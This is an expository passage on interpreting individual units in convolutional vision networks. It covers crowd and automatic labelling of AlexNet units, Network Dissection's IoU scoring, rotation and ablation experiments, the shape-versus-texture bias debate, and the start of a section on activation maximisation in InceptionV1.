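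Other workers accepted 90% of the object descriptions at conv5 but 68% at conv2, so it is less certain that the early object units detect objects than that the late ones do.

### Why buildings, lamps and beds

Zhou and colleagues found 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps at pool5 of the scene network. Units with the same label usually responded to different appearances. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the people units responded to figures of different sizes or people doing different things. The object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, which reflects the many animal categories in ImageNet.

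Zhou and colleagues tested two explanations for why the scene network developed units for some objects and not others, using 8,220 SUN photographs from the same 205 scene categories. One explanation was that the network develops units for the objects that appear most often. The correlation between how often an object appeared in the photographs and how many pool5 units responded to it was 0.54.

Alternatively, the network may develop units for the objects that best distinguish scenes. Zhou and colleagues tested how well each object, on its own, identified each scene category, and counted the categories for which it was the most informative object. The correlation between this count and the number of units that detected the object was 0.84. Frequent objects are often informative too, so the two explanations overlap, but an object's usefulness for the task accounts for the number of units considerably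 better than its frequency does.

In the scene network, 115 of the 256 pool5 units did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues thought this could reflect incomplete learning or an additional representation based on textures or parts.

A unit found this way can also recognise its object in unfamiliar photographs, though imperfectly. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested an airplane unit in a VGG-16 trained on 365 scene categories, which include airfields and runways but not airplanes. Using only a threshold on the unit's highest activation, they separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a harder test than looking at the images that activate the unit most, because balanced accuracy counts missed airplanes as well as false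 alarms.

### Task, photographs and depth

The two AlexNets had the same layers and nearly the same measured receptive fields, but their late units responded to different things, so depth alone cannot determine what a late layer detects. Depth does seem to determine the general order in which concepts appear, since both networks responded to similar simple elements in their early layers and to objects in their later ones.

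The difference affects how useful the late layers are for other tasks. In *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) trained linear classifiers on the activations of each network's second fully connected layer. On a benchmark of 397 scene categories, the scene network's activations gave 54.3% accuracy and the object network's gave 42.6%. The object network did better on the object photographs of Caltech-256, with 67.0% accuracy compared with 45.3% for the scene network.

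Stronger evidence comes from retraining a network on a second task. In their 2017 study, Zhou and colleagues continued training the object network on scenes and used their automatic labels to track which concepts its conv5 units detected. One dog unit came to respond to horses, another to cows, and a unit for white dogs to waterfalls. But 139 of the 256 units kept their concept, and most of the others switched to one with a similar shape, texture or colour. When they retrained the scene network on objects, 135 units kept their concept. About half of the units could thus serve either task, although some may have stayed the same only because continued training starts from a solution that already works.

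None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of the task from the effect of the photographs. ImageNet pictures usually show one large object, while Places pictures show many smaller ones. Since a pool5 unit depends on a region about 70 pixels wide, it would tend to cover a dog's head in an ImageNet picture and a whole chair in a Places picture, whatever the labels were. This could explain much of the reason the object network had more part detectors and the scene network more object detectors. A cleaner experiment would train two networks on the same photographs with different labels. The labels probably affect which objects the units detect, because an object's usefulness for naming scenes predicted its number of detectors much better than its frequency did.

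Later work suggests that the task's influence has limits. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) correlated the activations of units in eight models on the same images. The models included classifiers, image generators and models trained without class labels. It found units that responded to the same concepts in different models. This shows that some concepts emerge under very different training, but it does not show that most concepts do.

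*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) likewise found many dimensions that recurred across a diverse set of vision models. These shared dimensions tended to capture conceptual properties of objects, while those specific to a single model tended to capture lower-level visual properties. The two AlexNets would suggest almost the reverse, since their early layers were alike and their late layers differed. The findings are compatible if different tasks lead to many of the same object concepts but give them very different numbers of units, as with the 15 dog units in one AlexNet and the 15 building units in the other. In the 2026 comparison, models trained on semantic tasks had more of the shared dimensions than models trained on geometric or two-dimensional tasks.

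## Scoring every unit against labelled images

Paying people to describe every unit is feasible for one AlexNet but impractical for a very large network or a comparison of dozens of networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with a dataset that already records where each concept appears. A program can then score every unit on every concept, using the same criterion for all networks.

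### From activations to a label

The dataset, called Broden, combines several collections of photographs, most of which have labels for individual pixels. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A program also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, and one pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each unit $k$, the method runs Broden's images through the network and finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image by interpolation and marks the pixels where the map reaches $T_k$. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union,

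$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $|\cdot|$ counts pixels. The sums cover only images that have at least one label of the same type as $c$, such as a material or an object part. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU for some concept exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept with the highest score. The procedure uses only the forward pass, so it works on any CNN and needs no gradients.

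Suppose Broden had only three images, two of them with lamps, and a unit responded as follows:

| Image | Lamp pixels | Pixels marked for the unit | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 4 | 25 |

The IoU is 4/25 = 0.16, four times the cutoff, although the unit marked none of the second lamp and seven of its eleven pixels were not on a lamp. If only two pixels had overlapped, the union would have been 27 and the IoU 0.07, which is still enough to count the unit as a lamp detector. When the marked region and the concept cover the same number of pixels, an overlap of about 8% is enough to pass.

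Still, a unit is unlikely to pass by accident. If 0.5% of pixels are marked at random, the expected IoU is at most about 0.005, however common the concept is. A fairly good detector can also have a low IoU, because imprecise outlines lower the score. At AlexNet's conv5, neighbouring activations are 16 pixels apart, so the enlarged map cannot follow the outline of a small object closely. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues tested on ImageNet in 2020 distinguished airplanes from other objects fairly well, but its IoU was only 0.09 under a similar procedure.

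But the cutoff is strict for very common concepts. Each unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a colour covers 20% of them, a unit that marks only that colour still has an IoU of only 0.5/20 = 0.025. No unit can count as a detector of a colour that covers more than about an eighth of all pixels.

The 0.5% threshold also affects the labels. Zhou and colleagues varied it in the longer version of the study and found that looser thresholds assigned more units to colours, textures and large regions. One unit detected paintings and another detected horses at the strict threshold, but "brown" was the best label for both at a loose one. A label therefore describes a unit's strongest activations, much as a set of top images does, but the IoU also counts the labelled examples that the unit missed.

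### Colours early, objects late

Bau and colleagues scored the units in all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places. Detectors for colours and textures were the most common in conv1 and conv2, while detectors for objects and parts appeared mostly at conv5.

Workers checked the labels for units of the Places network that people had already agreed on a valid description for. For each unit, the workers saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The test compared the automatic labels with the earlier human descriptions.

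| Share of phrases judged descriptive | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138 of the layer's 256 units. At conv1, 37% of 57 units is about 21 of the layer's 96.

The poor result at conv1 is probably due mainly to Broden's vocabulary. Broden labels 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of object part, but only 47 textures and 11 colours. It has few suitable words for edges at particular orientations, which conv1 filters typically respond to. The same problem can occur in higher layers, as when a conv4 unit that people described as "horizontal lines" received the automatic label "crosswalk". People also found textures hard to name at conv1, where other workers accepted 68% of the human descriptions of texture units and 92% of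 those of colour units. The automatic texture labels were poor even at conv5, where workers accepted 39% of them and 75% of the object labels.

The vocabulary also affects the usual summary of a layer, its number of unique detectors, which is how many different concepts have at least one unit. A layer that responded only to colours could have at most 11 unique detectors, however many units it had, so these counts exaggerate the contrast between early and late layers. But the trend does not depend on Broden, because the workers' free descriptions also went from mostly colours at conv1 to mostly objects at conv5.

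A deeper network shows more of the order in which concepts appear. In 2020, Bau and colleagues scored every convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16, using the top 1% of activations and labels from a segmentation network instead of people. At conv5_1, the units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Two layers later, at conv5_3, the last layer, they matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts was highest at conv5_1 and the number of objects at conv5_3, as the standard account predicts. However, the number of parts fell by only three, so the later layer mostly added objects to the parts rather than replacing them.

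Units within a single layer do not seem to progress from simple to complex concepts during training. Bau and colleagues examined conv5 of the Places AlexNet at intervals during training and found that object and part detectors began to emerge after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. They found no sign that the layer detected textures or materials before objects. Some units did change concept, though. Zhou and colleagues reported that two units that eventually detected cars and airplanes had earlier detected roads.

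### Architectures and training tasks

Because the procedure is automatic, the two studies could compare many networks. ResNet-152 had the largest number of unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet-161 (whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly), VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggested that greater depth makes units more interpretable.

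But these networks differ in the number of units, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. VGG-16 had the most unique detectors relative to the size of the layer. A separate experiment tested the effect of width by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripling conv5 from 256 to 768 units. The wider layer had many more unique detectors, although accuracy hardly changed. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more. Width can therefore produce part of the difference between architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

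Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, which agrees with the earlier crowd labels. But part of this difference could come from the test images, because one of Broden's main sources is a collection of scene photographs, which look more like Places images than ImageNet images.

The training task made a larger difference. Bau and colleagues also scored versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, on tasks such as reassembling a scrambled image, colouring a grey photograph or predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. These networks developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colouring network, which never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. However, a small ResNet that Zhou and colleagues trained to produce captions had many object detectors. Networks can therefore develop many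 object detectors without class labels, but apparently not from every task that uses photographs.

Networks with more object detectors also tended to have higher accuracy when a linear classifier used their last-layer activations to classify a new dataset. This may be weak evidence about the detectors themselves, because networks trained with labels and those trained without them formed two separate clusters, and the first group had both more detectors and higher accuracy. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues also objected in 2018 that greater size and depth alone could increase both.

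### Rotating the units

If a layer contains information about dogs, that information could lie along almost any direction (a weighted sum of the layer's activations), not necessarily in a single unit. Bau and colleagues quote an earlier claim that random combinations of units are no harder to interpret than the units themselves. If that were true, naming individual units would tell us little about how the network organises its information.

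To test this, Bau and colleagues took the 256 activations that AlexNet's conv5 produces at each position, written as a vector $f(x)$, and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix $Q$. Each new "unit" is then a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. No information is lost, because the transpose $Q^T$ reverses the rotation. If $g$ stands for the rest of the network, one can define $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$, and then

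$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x)),$$

so the rotated network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

A layer might have two units, one for lamps with activation $a$ and one for dogs with activation $b$. Rotating by 45 degrees could give $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. The first new unit responds to both lamps and dogs, and the second is positive for lamps and negative for dogs. The next layer can still recover $a$ and $b$ by adding and subtracting, but no unit detects only dogs any more.

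The rotated conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. To test whether training could compensate for the rotation, Zhou and colleagues froze the network up to pool5 and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

The original units match nameable concepts far more often than random directions do, which is good evidence against the claim about random combinations. The matches are therefore not just a result of the layer being informative. The difference probably arises because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training affects the units differently from other directions.

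However, random directions are a weak baseline, because each one mixes nearly all the units. The experiment doesn't show that a unit is the best direction for its concept, or that the concept is confined to one unit, because a direction chosen to fit the concept could do better. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) therefore counts such directions as units too, along with the features of sparse autoencoders. The rotated network also classifies equally well, so accuracy doesn't require units that people can name.

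Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the layer, but they did not test this explanation directly.

A random combination of units can match a concept less well than a single unit does, even when the images that activate it most strongly consistently show that concept. Zhou and colleagues show one such combination whose top images consistently contain heads, although its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single head unit.

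### Parts spread over several channels

Network Dissection scores each unit separately, so it misses a concept that several units represent together. In a study of semantic parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found reasonably good detectors in an AlexNet for 34 of 105 annotated parts. They also measured how much combining filters improves detection. At layer 5, the best single filter for each part had a mean average precision of 19.0%, and the best combination had 24.2%. At layer 1, combining filters raised the mean only from 9.0% to 9.6%.

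The benefit of combining filters varied greatly between parts. For the body of an airplane, a combination of 49 filters raised the score from 29.3% to 46.3%. For a person's head, one filter reached 58.2% and adding others did not help. The filters in a good combination complemented each other, for example by responding to different appearances of a wheel. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead took the same number of individually best filters, the mean score was 18.8%, slightly worse than for the best filter alone. All 256 filters together scored 9.2%, because irrelevant filters added many false alarms.

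The gain from combining filters is probably somewhat overstated, because the search chose and scored each combination on the same images. The network had also been trained on these images.

Across the 105 parts, a part's average size correlated with its detection score (0.7). Usefulness to the network also seems to matter. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out each part and measured how far the score for the object fell, and this fall also correlated with the detection score (0.65). Size and usefulness are hard to separate because blacking out a large part also removes more of the object.

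Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, made a more direct case that groups of channels encode parts. They ran photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time through a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. At each position in pool4, they took the activations of all 512 channels as a vector and scaled it to length 1, so that only the relative strengths of the channels mattered. They then clustered these vectors, and counted a new patch as a detection of a cluster's part if its vector was close enough to the cluster's centre.

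For each part, they compared the best cluster with the best single channel:

| Vehicle | Best single channel (mean average precision) | Best cluster (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Airplane | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Bicycle | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Motorbike | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The clusters outperformed the channels even though there were fewer to choose from. Cars had only 176 clusters after similar ones were merged, compared with 512 channels. The clusters did have an advantage, because Wang and colleagues formed a separate set for each kind of vehicle, whereas every channel had to serve all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Many clusters were also imperfect part detectors, responding to two or more parts that look alike, such as a car's side window and front window.

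These results are compatible with the rotation experiment. Single units match concepts much better than random mixtures of units, but a well-chosen pattern across many units often matches an object part better still. A unit labelled "wheel" may therefore carry only some of what the layer encodes about wheels.

### Removing units

Neither IoU nor average precision shows whether the network uses a detector. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested how much selective units matter in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They calculated each unit's selectivity for the class that activated it most, then set the unit's activation to zero and measured how much the network's overall performance fell.

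For the digits network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative relationship came mostly from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Removing highly selective units from the ImageNet network also did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods focusing on highly selective units may be misleading.

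They also found that networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned the real ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images with the correct labels, removing units affected the five that performed best on new images less than the five that performed worst. So heavy reliance on a few units might be a sign of poor learning.

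In 2020, Bau and colleagues got very different results by measuring the damage separately for each class. They set units in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16 to zero and tested how well the network could tell one class from all the others. They ranked the units by their effect on training images, then measured the damage on new images.

For "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results of removing different sets of the layer's 512 units were:

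| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for other classes. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

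Much of the disagreement with Morcos and colleagues comes from averaging over classes, as the 2018 ablation study by Zhou and colleagues had already suggested. Suppose that removing a unit lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on each of two classes and leaves the other 363 unchanged. Overall accuracy then falls by 40/365, or about 0.1 points, so the unit looks almost irrelevant even though it matters for two classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes and some not at all.

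Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, however. With only ten classes, a loss of 20 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, which should be easier to notice. The more important difference is probably that a unit can detect a concept without being selective for a class. A snow detector may respond to ski resorts, glaciers and snowfields, so it would have low class selectivity even if it detected snow perfectly. Morcos and colleagues caution that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as snow. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) also reported in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that "interpretable" units are not critical to how well a network generalises, but they too used that word for units with high class selectivity.

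In the VGG-16, units among the four most important for many classes tended to match their concepts more closely than units important for one class or none. We would expect this if the network recognises scenes using shared detectors for things like snow and trees. But Bau and colleagues chose which units to remove by their effect on accuracy, not by their IoU. Their experiment therefore shows that a class depends on a small group of units, which for ski resorts includes recognisable detectors. It is less direct evidence that units with a high IoU generally matter more than units that no label fits.

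## Whether late layers respond to objects or to textures

A unit that Network Dissection labels "elephant" may respond only to grey, wrinkled skin, because the pixels people marked as elephant include the skin. A network's score for "elephant" may also depend only on the skin. Ordinary photographs can't show whether the unit or the score depends on an elephant's outline or its skin, because the two almost always appear together.

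### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, not just its silhouette. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with many bottles also counted as a texture.

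The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, elephant and bottle. They kept only pictures that AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. Combining the objects with the textures gave 1,280 images, of which 1,200 had the shape of one category and the texture of another. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

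In one example, ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. When the cat had elephant skin, the most probable class was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. Over the whole set, the decisions that matched one of the two cues divided as follows:

| | Matched the shape | Matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
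| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported shape and texture choices separately for their own ResNet-50. It chose the shape category for 11.7% of images and the texture category for 48.4%, which gives a "shape bias" of 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. About 40% of its answers matched neither cue. AlexNet, which most of the unit studies examined, had the weakest texture bias of the four networks, so the objection is weaker for AlexNet than for VGG-16.

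Geirhos and colleagues also redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the class. After training on these stylised images, ResNet-50 made 81% of its cue-conflict decisions by shape. The texture bias therefore comes from the training data rather than the architecture alone.

Routine training choices also contribute to texture bias. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph and often cut off part of the object's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, combined with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, raised it to 62.2%, although ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

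### Classifying ImageNet from small patches

A network may have little reason to learn whole shapes if small details already identify the class. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far such details suffice. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 convolutions replace most of the 3×3 ones, so that the receptive field of the last layer is only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores each patch separately and averages the results:

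$$S_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p),$$

where $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches, $f(x_p)$ is a list of 2,048 features and $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$. Because this is a plain average, it makes no difference to the score where in the image a patch lies.

Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50, training and testing each network either on photographs or on stylised images:

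| Patch width (pixels) | Share of image area | Top-5 accuracy, photographs | Top-5 accuracy, stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge reported slightly higher accuracies on photographs, 80.5% for 17 pixels and 87.6% for 33, and noted that the 17-pixel version matches AlexNet. AlexNet's own receptive field is 19 pixels wide after its first pooling layer. The narrow fields of early layers therefore don't explain why those layers fail to identify object categories. BagNet applies many more layers to the same small area, and that seems to matter more than the width of the field.

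The patches that gave BagNet the most evidence for a class were often unexpected. For the tench, a large fish, they showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in ImageNet photographs tend to hold the fish up. For flamingos they showed beaks. Fingers and beaks are local features, but they aren't textures in the sense of uniform surface patterns, so BagNet's accuracy is better evidence for local features in general than for texture.

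BagNet shows what a network could do with ImageNet, but ordinary networks may work differently. Of those Brendel and Bethge tested, VGG-16 behaved most like BagNet. When they scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves texture but destroys the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm preserves correlations between a network's features, which probably helped VGG-16. But when they masked parts of unaltered photographs, parts more than 30 pixels apart still affected VGG-16's class score almost independently. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 combined information from distant parts more.

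### What each layer contains

The cue-conflict test measures a network's final answer, so the late layers could contain shape information even if the classifier at the end gives it little weight.

Hermann and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on the activations of networks with frozen weights. One classifier was trained to identify the shape in a cue-conflict image and another the texture; chance accuracy was 6.25%. Using activations from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, after pooling, the classifiers reached 77.9% accuracy for shape and 65.6% for texture. Shape accuracy was higher than texture accuracy in all the convolutional layers, although texture accuracy increased with depth. In the fully connected layers, shape accuracy fell while texture accuracy rose.

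AlexNet's convolutional layers contain more shape information than its classifications reflect. This is less true of ResNet-50. At its last convolutional layer, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture, so texture was already ahead before the classifier. Shape accuracy fell further when the network averaged its activations over all positions, presumably because averaging discards the spatial layout.

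The gap between the shape and texture scores should be interpreted with some caution, because nobody knows how recognisable each cue is in these images. People instructed to favour texture identified it correctly only 14.2% of the time. The images were also made with style transfer, which uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so they are not independent of the kind of network being tested.

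In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of each of five stages of ResNet-50 encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They gave the network pairs of images that shared only a shape (one photograph in two styles) or only a texture (two photographs in one style). If a unit's responses to the two images in such pairs are strongly correlated, the unit carries information about what the images share. They used these correlations to estimate the shares of each stage that encode shape and texture. The shares are not counts of identifiable units.

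They also trained a small convolutional read-out on each stage to mark objects in photographs. One version only separated objects from background, and the other assigned a category to every pixel. The scores are mean IoU, the overlap measure that Network Dissection also uses.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape share | Texture share | Outline read-out | Category read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7% | 4.6% |
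| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6% | 50.9% |

Shape's share rises with depth, but texture's share is still about twice as large at the last stage. Outlines become available well before categories, and by stage 3 the read-out could separate objects from the background moderately well but could rarely classify them correctly. Islam and colleagues describe the amount of shape in the early stages as surprising, but the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 already gave 48.0% for outlines and 6.1% for categories. The stage-1 scores are therefore not evidence that the network learned shape, but the scores from stage 3 onward probably are.

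Training on stylised images changed the shape and texture shares almost only in the last two stages. At stage 5, shape rose to 26.2% and texture fell to 23.3%. The scene and object AlexNets also differed mainly in their late layers. However, Geirhos and colleagues started their stylised training from ImageNet weights. If Islam and colleagues used those networks, the early stages may have kept their ImageNet weights.

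A layer's texture information also need not match the way people sort textures. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, compared five layers in each of twelve ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, with human labels. They summarised a layer's response to an image by how strongly each pair of channels was active in the same places,

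$$G_{ij} = \sum_p a_i(p)\, a_j(p),$$

which ignores where in the image the activity occurred. They grouped 5,640 texture images into 47 clusters by the similarity of these matrices, and checked the clusters against 47 categories from human annotators, such as "striped" and "woven".

Agreement generally increased with depth and was highest in the last of the five layers in most networks. It reached at most about 2.7 bits, compared with $\log_2 47 \approx 5.5$ bits for perfect agreement. Late layers thus organise textures more as humans do than early layers, but the match is still only partial. This is compatible with the falling texture share in ResNet-50, because a smaller share of a layer's activity could depend on texture and still distinguish the categories better.

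De Paolis and colleagues also found no significant correlation between this agreement and Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. With only twelve networks, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. They interpret the earlier work as placing texture bias mainly in the final decision stage, which the results for AlexNet support better than those for ResNet-50.

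### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cue-conflict experiment. They point out that its "textures" also carried colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the network far more evidence of texture than of shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. The silhouettes affect only the human results, but the other two problems could have inflated the networks' texture bias.

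They also argue that a forced choice between conflicting cues reveals which cue is more salient, not which one a network depends on. So they removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

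The table gives each network's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original photographs. ConvNeXt V2 is a recent convolutional design, and CLIP is a vision transformer trained to match images with text.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
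| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The rows can usefully be compared because every network was tested with the same alterations. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's score when local shape was disrupted, which is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' view that training matters a great deal.

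The comparison between local shape and texture is weaker because the alterations were not equally strong. In a check of very similar settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by the paper's measure, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle even if it depended equally on both cues.

Shuffling also damages local detail. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel window in a shuffled image crosses a seam. This would affect even a BagNet, which ignores the arrangement of its patches. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and can introduce artefacts of this kind. Their case has further support from a test that suppressed two cues together, in which networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

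The balance also depends on the training images. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call local evidence shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues count the edge of a beak as local shape, but style transfer may carry it over as part of a "texture". Both experiments suggest that a ResNet-50 with basic ImageNet training depends heavily on small details and much less on how they are arranged across the whole image.

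### What "object-level" can mean in a late layer

When a single late unit is called "object-level", we can safely conclude only that its strong activations tend to coincide with an object, such as an elephant. The unit may be responding to skin, the edge of an ear or a whole head. The layer-5 map that responded to grass may differ from such a unit only in that the local patterns it detects usually belong to grass rather than to an object.

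AlexNet's last convolutional layer can contain information about a cat's overall shape even if none of its units detects cat-shaped outlines. Each pool5 unit depends mainly on a small part of the image, so information about a large object's outline has to be spread over several positions. The shape classifiers that Hermann and colleagues trained could combine those positions because they used the entire layer.

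Showing that a particular unit detects cats by their shape would require recording its activation on cue-conflict images and checking that it stays high for a cat with elephant skin and low for an elephant with cat fur. The class scores that Geirhos and colleagues tested can't show this, because they also depend on how later layers weight the unit.

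## InceptionV1 from single neurons to learned feature directions

Researchers have examined individual units most closely in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), usually trained on ImageNet. The network has three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by nine "mixed" layers, mixed3a to mixed5b, each with four parallel branches. Work on this network usually calls a unit a "neuron".

### Synthesising an image for a unit

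In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used activation maximisation to picture the classes of an ImageNet network. They looked for the image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, measured as differences from the average training image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. They started from an image of zeros. With the penalty, the usual gradient step becomes

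$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I\right),$$

so the penalty pulls every pixel back towards the average.

The penalty limits how extreme the pixels become but not how abruptly they change. Ten pixels that are all 5 above the average add $250\lambda$ to the penalty, and so do ten that alternate between 5 above and 5 below. Noise can also raise an activation efficiently, because many tiny changes add up. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a person would hardly notice if each moved by 1. But if the gradient's average size were 0.0001 and stayed roughly constant, moving each value by 1 in the favourable direction would raise the activation by about 15.

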